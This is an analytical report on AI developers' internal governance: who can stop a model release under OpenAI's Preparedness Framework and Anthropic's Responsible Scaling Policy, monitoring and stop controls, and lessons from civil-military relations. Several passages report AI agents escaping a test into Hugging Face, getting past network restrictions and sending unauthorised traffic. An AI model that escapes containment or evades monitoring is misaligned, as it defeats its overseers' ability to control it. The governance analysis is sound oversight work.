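# Whether policy teams can bind deployment engineers at AI developers to written safety commitments

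## Who writes safety commitments, who ships models, and what it means to be bound

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish written safety commitments. Most of these concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Each company says what it will test and what protections it will have in place before it releases a model. The employees who draft the commitments rarely have authority over the engineers who train and release the models, so whether the commitments change what the engineers do depends on other arrangements inside the company and, increasingly, on law.

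One early commitment concerned compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Compute is scarce, and every research team wants more of it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team named Superalignment, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

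Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen anonymous sources that the team never got close to the promised share. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so this is one side's account. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and the one source who disagreed with the others disputed only when the trouble had started.

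A breach would have been hard to prove in any case. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have refused most requests until 2026 and still been on schedule. The announcement set no yearly amounts and named nobody to check. It also left open whose work counted, since OpenAI described the new team as its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board, and Kahn's sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win an argument about chips. He stopped working at the company after the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman,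 in November 2023, and most of the sources said the team's access to compute got worse from then on.

OpenAI's more recent rule on monitoring uses about the same fraction of compute. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models above a stated level of capability, at roughly 20% compute overhead. The model that escaped had no such monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The rule applies to each training run, and the monitor is either on or off during a run, so compliance is far easier to check than it is for a share of a budget over four years. So far, though, the public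 has mainly OpenAI's word that it follows the rule.

### The people and their bosses

Policy staff are the employees who draft, interpret or oversee a developer's safety rules but do not build or release its models. They write the commitments, rulings on what phrases in them mean, and answers to regulators. They usually report to a head of policy, legal affairs or safety.

Safety researchers run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its protections hold. At OpenAI the results go into two documents, which took their present form in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections and the evidence that they work. OpenAI has reorganized its safety researchers more than once. After the Superalignment team's leaders quit, the company moved the team's researchers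 into its wider research arm (Holmes, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, 2024). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, and a spokesperson said that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts and notes that they agree that separate senior people answer for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

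Deployment engineers train models, configure them and put them into use, either inside the developer or at a customer. They produce the running system, including the filters and monitors around it. Product managers decide what the product should do and when it should launch. Developers have published much less about where these two groups sit in the organization than about where their safety staff sit. In an ordinary software company, both groups report through product and engineering managers, and AI developers are probably similar.

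Executives decide questions that the groups below them cannot settle. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the risk evidence and makes recommendations, leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees leadership's decisions. Anthropic also has a body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

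The policy employee and the deployment engineer probably have no boss in common below the executive level. The engineer's manager has line authority, the power to give the engineer orders and to reward, discipline or dismiss them. The policy employee who wrote the safety rule does not have this authority over the engineer.

### The documents

People inside and outside these companies use "the safety policy" loosely for at least five kinds of document, only some of which contain instructions for engineers.

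| Document | Contents | Main readers | Does it address engineers directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer will assess and limit severe risks | Public, regulators, executives | Rarely; someone must translate it into tasks |
| Usage policy | What customers may and may not do with the model | Customers, enforcement staff | Only those who build the enforcement tools |
| Model behaviour specification | How the model should respond, and what it should refuse | Staff who train the model, public | Yes, as a target for training |
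| System card | Test results and protections for one model, published around its release | Public, outside researchers | No; it is a report |
| Internal procedure | Steps, permissions and approvals for a piece of work | Engineers and their managers | Yes |

A developer can move a risk from one kind of document to another, which also changes who is responsible for it. In its 2025 update, OpenAI moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of its safety framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its behaviour specification (the Model Spec), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work, but persuasion is not covered by the framework's central condition that a model with high capability in a listed category must have sufficient safeguards before deployment.

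Internal procedures get the least public attention but probably matter most to an engineer's daily work. In October 2024, Anthropic described some that it planned as part of a stricter security standard: authorisation by more than one person for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), compulsory review of production code, and security team review of infrastructure changes. Controls like these block an engineer's request until a colleague approves it, even if the engineer doesn't know the framework. Anthropic rightly labelled the published descriptions "non-binding", since planned controls don't restrict anyone until they are in place.

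### A launch on Thursday

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework bars any model above a certain capability threshold from shipping until its safeguards pass review. The product manager has scheduled a new model above that threshold to launch on Thursday and has told customers. By Tuesday, the safety researchers have tested about half of the filters that block dangerous requests. They have found nothing alarming but want until the following Monday to finish the review. The deployment engineer has a version ready to release, and their manager expects it out on time. The policy employee who drafted the rule hears about this on Tuesday afternoon.

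The company is fictional, but real developers face similar pressures. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 in 2023. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike a good balance. Risk thresholds now have consequences too. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* noted that this threshold had been theoretical until then.

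A rule is binding if it changes what engineers do when it conflicts with their deadline, either because something blocks a breach or because someone detects the breach and it has consequences. The definition requires a conflict because if the review had finished the week before, the launch would have complied with the rule and nobody would have learned whether the rule had any force.

Publication does not make a rule binding in this sense. OpenAI published the Superalignment promise on its website under the names of the team's two leaders. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is more candid about being an aspiration. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls the fullest form of that documentation, the safety case, an "aspirational north star".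 OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. An engineer who read the paper when it appeared would have learned what the company hoped to do, but little about what would happen to a run without the documentation.

Agreeing with a commitment does not bind people to it either. In the Thursday case, everyone may sincerely think the rule is good, and the product manager may still propose finishing the tests next week with the model already live, because half are done and the results are clean. When Leike resigned with his complaint about compute, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they were grateful to him and that the company needed to keep elevating its safety work. They could mean that and still decline the next request for chips.

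A rule that people usually follow is the hardest kind to distinguish from a binding one. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal in every case and said the extra days had produced better evaluations. That may well be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list. But when the work needed more time than the limit allowed, Anthropic exceeded the limit, and it then extended the interval to six months. Three days is a trivial overrun, but it is close to the four days that the policy employee in the Thursday case is asking for.

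### Four places to borrow force

A deployment engineer may get an instruction from a manager that conflicts with a written safety commitment. The manager can affect the engineer's pay, prospects and job, but the policy staff who wrote the commitment can't. They can explain the commitment and urge the engineer to follow it, and sometimes that will be enough. When it isn't, they need power from outside the policy team, which can come from four sources.

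The quickest way to bind engineers to a commitment is an executive's order. If an executive above both chains of command tells the product manager that the launch moves to next week, the conflict disappears, because the engineer's own manager now wants what the rule requires. OpenAI's compulsory monitoring began this way after an embarrassing failure. But an order lasts only as long as the executive supports it, and the executive also answers for revenue. The Superalignment team similarly depended on an influential person, who then left.

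A release gate is a step in training or release that nobody can pass until the system holds specified evidence or a recorded approval. The deployment engineer cannot ship a model without meeting that requirement, even when nobody from the policy team is present. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes something similar, a safety review that a model must have before it moves from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. How hard such a gate is to pass depends on what counts as a completed review and who can override the gate manually.

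An audit after a model ships can still influence the decision to ship it. If the engineer and the manager expect an examiner independent of the launch team to discover that the review was incomplete, and expect someone to be penalized for it, they may change their minds. Both the finding and the penalty are necessary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would get deep access to its models and systems. Evaluators with that access could detect a good deal, but their reports will bind engineers only if a bad finding leads to a penalty or stops a run.

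The remaining source is law, which applies to the executives themselves. Developers have begun to write separate documents to address it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and also covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Whether a commitment carries legal weight or is voluntary can therefore depend on which document it appears in, so the policy employee needs to know which one contains the Thursday rule. In the same month that OpenAI named its evaluators, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested those claims.

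This list leaves out conscience and professional pride, which probably account for most of the careful work that engineers do. A deployment engineer who thinks a launch is reckless may refuse to ship it, whatever the manager wants, and engineers like that are very valuable to a developer. But the engineer is then acting on their own judgement and would have refused even if the policy employee had never written the rule, whereas a colleague who thought the same half-finished tests were good enough would ship on Thursday.

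## Finding out who can stop a release

The policy employee in the Thursday case hears about the launch on Tuesday afternoon, which leaves about a day and a half to find someone who can hold it. The employee should start with the governance section of the company's safety framework, usually a page or two near the back, after the tables of dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability as one of the shared elements, meaning some plan for oversight from inside and outside the company. Almost any division of power fits that description, including one in which only the chief executive can stop a release.

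### Reading for decision rights

Most of the information about who can stop a release is in the verbs. If a group "recommends" or "advises", it holds an advisory right, and someone else can launch against its advice. If it "approves", it holds a sign-off right, provided that the release has to wait for the approval. "Oversees" can mean anything from attending a quarterly presentation to reversing a decision, so it tells the reader little unless the document also lists what the overseer can do. Sentences that don't say who decides are also suspect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but doesn't say who approves it.

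The reader also needs to know who appoints the holder of each right and who can remove them. A veto is much weaker if the person it constrains can replace its holder.

Under a deadline, reviewers more often give no answer than refuse, and a missing answer is easy to overlook. In the Thursday case, the safety researchers have asked for more time but have not refused. If the launch needs their approval, it can't go ahead until they finish their review. If it goes ahead unless they object, they can stop it only by objecting when their tests have found no problems so far, which most people would find awkward.

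### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

OpenAI's rules are in Appendix B of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders. For each release the framework covers, the group can find the safeguards sufficient, ask for more evidence, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. It sends its recommendation to the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

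Leadership doesn't have to wait for the SAG's recommendation. Appendix B allows it to decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". In the Thursday case, the SAG could ask for the remaining filter tests and the CEO could launch anyway, or launch before the SAG had met. The framework would still require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the SAG assesses whether they do. But the CEO can reject its assessment, so this apparently fixed condition on release depends on the judgement of someone who is also responsible for the launch.

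The CEO or the CEO's delegate also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Appendix B contains no rule for or against removing a member early.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. It makes one identifiable person accountable for each launch. A committee with a veto could delay an urgent safety fix as easily as a reckless release, and OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop suddenly. Advisers who can't block anything may also speak more freely. However, these advantages don't protect against a CEO who wants to rush a release.

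The SAG does decide some things outright. It approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This matters because a product manager can avoid the whole process by describing a new model as a minor update, and the SAG is the body that can reject that description. A policy employee who suspects this has happened should probably go to the SAG's chair first.

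The board sits above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. Appendix B's wording gives the power to reverse a decision to the board as a whole. Leadership has no stated duty to tell the committee or the board about a disputed launch beforehand, so the launch stands unless the directors learn of it and intervene. Reversal is also more useful for some releases than for others. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

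The SSC began in May 2024 as a committee that included Altman. In September 2024, OpenAI reorganized it as an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and announced that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. Appendix B gives the committee less power than this in its own name, and OpenAI's later agreements with state attorneys general are also relevant to this power. By 2026, OpenAI was describing the SSC as a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

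All this depends on version 2 still being in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted. No replacement seems to have appeared by late November, so OpenAI has been making its most serious release decisions so far under rules it is replacing. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, refers readers to Appendix B for details of deployment governance, and OpenAI still cited the Preparedness Framework when it rated Astra Critical in September. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a second Critical rating on 5 November.

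### Stops below the level of a release

Besides the launch decision, OpenAI has safety reviews between stages, which it described in a post on 18 November 2026. It says the determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the SSC oversees them. "May" is weaker than Appendix B, under which the SAG reviews every covered deployment. OpenAI could be describing an extra layer of review for moves that Appendix B never covered, such as routine internal use, which would add protection. It could also be describing the same decisions with less SAG involvement. An employee who wants to rely on the review needs to know which reading is correct and who makes the determinations.

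OpenAI has been much more exact about stopping a model that is already running. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule from August. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a violation.

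In a November post, OpenAI gave more details of its controls for stopping models. A "Control Room" can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's report on the same post, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

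These are good stop rights, better designed than anything in Appendix B, but they would not help on Thursday. They apply when a model is misbehaving, and as far as anyone knows, the Thursday model is behaving well. The problem is that half the tests are missing, which does not trigger an alarm.

### Anthropic: the chief executive and one other person

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) ties its main decision to a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers its released models and some internal ones. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The draft and the criticisms then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. They "promptly" share the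 decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ordinarily learn of it afterwards.

A launch can easily happen between two Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, but the policy sets out no approval procedure for that analysis. That leaves the RSO's standing duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, and the policy doesn't define "relevant". The RSO also makes judgement calls on what the policy means, so the RSO can presumably rule that a launch is relevant and that half a set of filter tests is not enough.

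That makes the RSO the most useful person for a policy employee to find. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent role, since nobody below the CEO approves a release unless the CEO delegates the decision. The natural reading of "the CEO and RSO" is that both must agree. If so, the RSO has a veto, and the decision is delayed until both respond. Anthropic has no written procedure for a disagreement between the two.

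The company has also written nothing about who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. The policy describes the holder as "a designated member of staff". In most companies the chief executive could replace such a person, and without a rule to the contrary it is safer to assume the same here. An RSO would need courage to use a veto against someone who can dismiss them, but the veto would still have some value because people would notice the dismissal and ask why.

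In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He replaced Sam McCandlish, another cofounder. A cofounder has standing that a hired compliance officer lacks and would be hard to push aside quietly. But Kaplan also answers for the research that produces the models, so he has a conflict of interest when he judges whether they are safe enough to release. Anthropic seems to have accepted that conflict in return for his seniority. That may be the right choice, since an independent officer whom nobody listens to would be worse, but the arrangement depends heavily on one person's character.

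The RSO's other duties concentrate more authority in the role. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, oversees its resources and receives reports of violations. To limit the conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and a board member must receive any complaint about the RSO.

The trust is the more unusual body. Anthropic set it up in 2023, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Its role in the safety framework was mostly consultative until 2026, when Anthropic gave it new powers over outside review and a right to regular briefings. Besides requesting a review, the trust can trigger one if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If the trust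 judges that the public version of that report leaves out too much for an outsider to assess the risk, Anthropic must have the report reviewed externally. The same judgement by the CEO, the RSO or the board alone also triggers a review.

The trust's consent is compulsory in one situation. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Silence from either blocks the decision, which makes this the strongest check on management in either company's framework. But it applies only when the comparison "plays a major role", and the policy doesn't assign anyone outside management to decide when it does. In practice, that decision will probably fall to the CEO and the RSO, the two people the clause restricts.

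So the trust is unlikely to matter for the Thursday launch. The product manager argues that the tests look fine so far, and that argument doesn't involve competitors.

### Four other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published frameworks with less detailed governance clauses. The table entries for these four are based on the 2025 versions. All four companies have had reason to revise their frameworks since then, so anyone who needs to rely on a clause should check for a later version.

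| Developer and text | Who prepares or reviews the case | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | SAG, appointed by leadership | CEO or delegate | Board can reverse; SSC reviews |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 (July 2026) | In-house experts, with internal criticism | CEO and RSO | Board and LTBT must approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
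| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance council | Nobody named in the release clause |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Research and product teams, other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Nobody named in the release clause |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Staff who submit assessments and a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named in the release clause |
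| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | "Risk owners" whom xAI intended to designate | Not specified | Not specified |

Google DeepMind's clause best handles cases where reviewers haven't responded. Once a model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels, general release must wait until a governance body has found the safety case adequate, so a launch can be held up without anyone having to object. But Google lists several councils that might be the right body and doesn't specify which one reviews the case. This gives a product manager some room to choose between them.

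Microsoft and Meta both leave the release decision to senior managers, who can approve, refuse or ask for more work. Microsoft at least gives it to the executives responsible for AI governance, who are presumably not under pressure to meet the product's deadline. A risk owner at xAI is responsible for reducing a particular risk, which is a different job from deciding whether to release a model.

### What policy staff hold in their own name

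None of these release clauses gives a policy team a vote, a veto or even a guaranteed hearing. Individual policy staff may well sit on the bodies that have such rights, since OpenAI's SAG is cross-functional and Google's councils are likely to include lawyers and policy specialists. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and need not renew their appointments.

Policy staff come closest to having a formal right in the process for changing the documents themselves. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the framework, and the general counsel and chief compliance officer are among those who can propose changes. The SAG and the heads of two safety teams can also propose them. One of those heads is the Head of Preparedness, whose team OpenAI denies disbanding. When the right belongs to a job title, it ends if the job is eliminated.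 Being able to propose changes also doesn't give a lawyer the power to hold a launch that violates the framework.

Policy staff have some useful rights as ordinary employees. Anyone at OpenAI can report a suspected breach or ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material. Anthropic shares lightly redacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Since early 2026 it has also let staff ask informally whether something would violate the policy, which is much more practical than a formal complaint when a release is days away. Policy staff at OpenAI can easily put a question on record by emailing to ask whether the SAG has made a recommendation on a model due for release, and what it was, but nobody is obliged to answer before the release.

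### The "Who Can Say No?" test

Even when a framework assigns rights clearly, outsiders may not know whether those rights work. To help them find out, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that developers state publicly who inside the company can stop the training or release of a model. They exclude anyone who can only recommend stopping or ask for a delay. They compare this to a rocket launch, where the controller asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown.

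An answer counts only if it has four parts. It must name the person who owns the decision, not a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect. It must include a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. It must also cite a case where someone used the power to stop a release, or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. The authors say they would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process.

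OpenAI does fairly well on dates and on stops. Appendix B and the later posts are dated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and was holding its largest planned run. IT之家 reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September. These stops were real and expensive, but they followed a break-in at another company, a worrying capability result and a further escape. They don't show what happens when the SAG advises against a launch and the CEO wants it.

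OpenAI gets half a mark for ownership. Its CEO is publicly known, but the delegate who may decide in his place is not, and the company's posts about the pauses say "we", so an outsider can't tell who gave the order. OpenAI provides plenty of numbers, but most aren't relevant here. The 35-second and 30-minute figures measure how fast it can stop a workload, not how often anyone challenges a decision or whether the challenge changes it. A better figure would be how many of the SAG's recommendations leadership rejected last year. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so it has the data, and publishing that number would reveal nothing about its models.

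Anthropic's policy is dated and identifies its two owners more clearly, though it gives the RSO only by title. Its numbers describe procedure: a report every three to six months, at least 200 employees who see the unredacted version, and 30 days for an outside reviewer to comment. The board gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. These presumably include roughly the count the test requires, but they aren't public. The policy doesn't record anyone using or testing a stop. The Risk Reports would be a better place to look for one, since they have to discuss noteworthy departures from earlier plans.

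Rosenbacke and colleagues also complain that no developer has described who outside the company can stop anything. The trust's approval right at Anthropic is a partial exception, if a body the company created counts as outside. ITPro describes generous access for the assessors OpenAI brought in this November, including source code, training data and unfinished models, but no power to halt a run.

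### What the test misses

A company whose chief executive decides everything could pass this test. It would name the chief executive, give a date, publish a count of decisions that changed after a complaint, and point to a training run it paused. A policy employee who objected to a launch would still have nobody to appeal to except the chief executive who wants it. The test shows that someone can stop a release, but not that anyone besides the chief executive can.

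The paper also omits appointment and removal, which is strange because it covers who can fire an outside supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Answers to the same questions about the RSO and every member of the SAG would reveal more about both companies than the date does.

The four parts also don't cover what happens when no one responds. Elsewhere, the paper praises rules that take effect by default, such as stock exchanges suspending trading at a preset level, and calls for every AI agent to have an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Applied to releases, that idea would favour Google DeepMind's wording over OpenAI's, although a developer could meet all four requirements under either.

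Someone with the authority to stop work also has to learn of a problem in time. Drawing on a United Nations expert panel, the authors recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. For those two months it hardly mattered who could stop the work, because the people who had seen the traffic didn't know there was anything to stop. The authors propose publishing how long each model takes to build and to check, which would help. But their minimum answer requires only one number, and a developer can choose something other than these times.

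There is little evidence for the test itself. The paper supports it with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and several theories of governance, but acknowledges that none of the theories shows that its measures will work. The test is best used as a quick way to catch empty answers. A policy employee can put the same questions to their own company in an afternoon, and should also ask who can dismiss the person named and whether the launch waits if that person doesn't reply.

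## What armed forces show about splitting authority

AI developers have been dividing up the power to stop a release for only a few years, but armed forces have a much longer record with a similar problem. A civilian government has the right to direct its generals, but the generals know more about fighting and have the weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, describes the aim as a military strong enough to protect the state and obedient enough not to threaten it. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes his statement of the principle from democratic theory: "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge".

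The policy employee in the Thursday case has a weaker form of the same problem. They know what the safety rule is for, but the engineer understands the model better and has it ready to release. Much of the writing on civilian control deals with conduct less extreme than a coup, such as officers stalling or exaggerating the drawbacks of an option they dislike, and engineers can do those things too.

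### Leaving the experts alone, or making them agree

Samuel Huntington gave the best-known answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when to use force and for what purpose, and officers plan and run the operations without interference. Huntington expected this autonomy to give the country a competent army that defers to civilians. Officers would defer, as Risa Brooks explains in her 2020 article *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, because careers spent mastering the "management of violence", away from politics, would lead them to regard political activity as foreign to their work.

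Huntington called the alternative subjective control, in which civilians make the officers more like civilians so that both groups want the same things. He disliked this, partly because civilians are not a single group. A king, a parliament or a party can each try to fill the officer corps with its own supporters, and whichever succeeds has the army on its side against the others.

At an AI developer, objective control would mean that executives and policy staff set the limit, such as the rule in the Thursday case, and engineers alone decide how to build the safeguards. Subjective control would mean hiring, training and promoting engineers who worry about severe risks, until they would do what the rule requires even without it. Huntington's objection applies here too, because product managers also want engineers to share their aims, and they see the engineers every day. A company that relies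 on shared values may end up with engineers who care mostly about meeting launch dates.

Objective control needs a clear line between the two kinds of decision, and critics doubt that there is one. Ashbrook Center (2007) lists the unclear line as one of three objections to Huntington, along with the Cold War record and his account of the late nineteenth-century army, which was less isolated than he claimed. For the Thursday launch, someone has to decide whether half a set of clean filter tests is enough. The engineer can reasonably call that a technical judgement, and the policy employee can reasonably call it a judgement about how much risk to accept.

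Even experts who stay within their authority can serve the organization badly. Brooks's example is the 2009 review of American strategy in Afghanistan, in which General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large troop commitment. Accounts of the review suggest that military leaders underplayed the political limits on what the troops could achieve and were closed to other options. Ten years later, McChrystal said that the war had been the civilians' responsibility and that, as a "technician", he had needed the troops. An engineer who thinks their job is to ship the product and that someone else is responsible for the risk behaves in much the same way.

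Brooks also finds the theory circular. Huntington recognized professional officers partly by their absence from politics, so an officer who is sure of being a professional can assume that nothing he does is political. She cites surveys of veterans who had served at high levels. In the late 1990s, 28% thought resignation in protest was an appropriate response to an "unwise" order. In 2013, 63% thought so, and 23% thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. The respondents were retired and answering a hypothetical question, so the figures are weak evidence of how often serving officers disobey. They suggest, however, that officers were less committed to deferring to civilians than Huntington expected. According to the Ashbrook Center, many officers have read his book as giving them the right to insist that civilians take their advice.

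The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied to Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He agreed that officers should stay out of party politics but thought other political roles were unavoidable, and he relied on education and what he called "military honor" to keep officers in check. For engineers, this means teaching them what the safety rules are for and making compliance a matter of professional pride. This is sensible, but compliance still depends on the experts' own character, as it does in Huntington's theory.

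Later critics wanted civilians to do more. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) praised wartime leaders, including Lincoln and Churchill, who questioned their generals closely about military detail. A policy employee can do the same only by learning enough about the filters to ask questions the engineer can't dismiss. Canada never adopted Huntington's bargain. Kasurak's *Huntington in Canada* (2020) found that the Canadian armed forces had argued for objective control since 1963, while political leaders mostly paid little attention. Civilians remained in charge, so a government can evidently keep control of its experts without promising them an area to run themselves.

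### Working, shirking and getting caught

*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats the problem as one of agency, where a principal gives a task to an agent who may want something else. Officers decide whether to obey based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Feaver calls it "working" when an agent does what the principal wants and "shirking" when the agent does something else. The word "shirking" is misleading, since it can take a lot of effort. A general who leaks a plan to stop it is shirking, and so is an engineer who works all weekend to ship a model that hasn't passed its review.

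The principal has to decide how closely to monitor. The review in Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that monitoring is likely to be less intrusive when it takes more resources. Feaver tested his theory on the Cold War and found that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians had never adopted objective control. They kept monitoring, and officers sometimes shirked anyway. This is good evidence against Huntington's account of how the United States prevailed, though one country's history can't show that it prevailed because of monitoring.

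A heavily simplified version of the argument fits on one line. It is not Feaver's full model. An agent complies when

*p × L > g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from skipping the rule. Suppose that skipping a review saves ten days, and that the penalty is as unwelcome to the engineer as thirty days of delay. The engineer complies only if *p* is greater than 10/30, or one third. In the Thursday case, skipping the rest of the review saves four days, so with the same penalty a chance of detection above about 13% is enough.

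The weak part is the penalty, *L*, which approaches zero if executives reward the launch. The chance of detection, *p*, cannot exceed 1, so once *L* is smaller than the gain, *g*, no amount of monitoring will deter a breach. An engineer who gains ten days and expects a penalty worth eight will skip the review even if discovery is certain. Logs, audits and outside evaluators raise only *p*, so they won't deter anyone if everyone knows that a successful launch excuses the breach.

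*L* also depends on whether anyone will impose the penalty after finding the breach. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two generals who they think were almost certainly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and he finished his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that proof of a breach doesn't guarantee punishment. Powell was very popular and Clinton was new to the job. An engineer who would be hard to replace may have similar protection.

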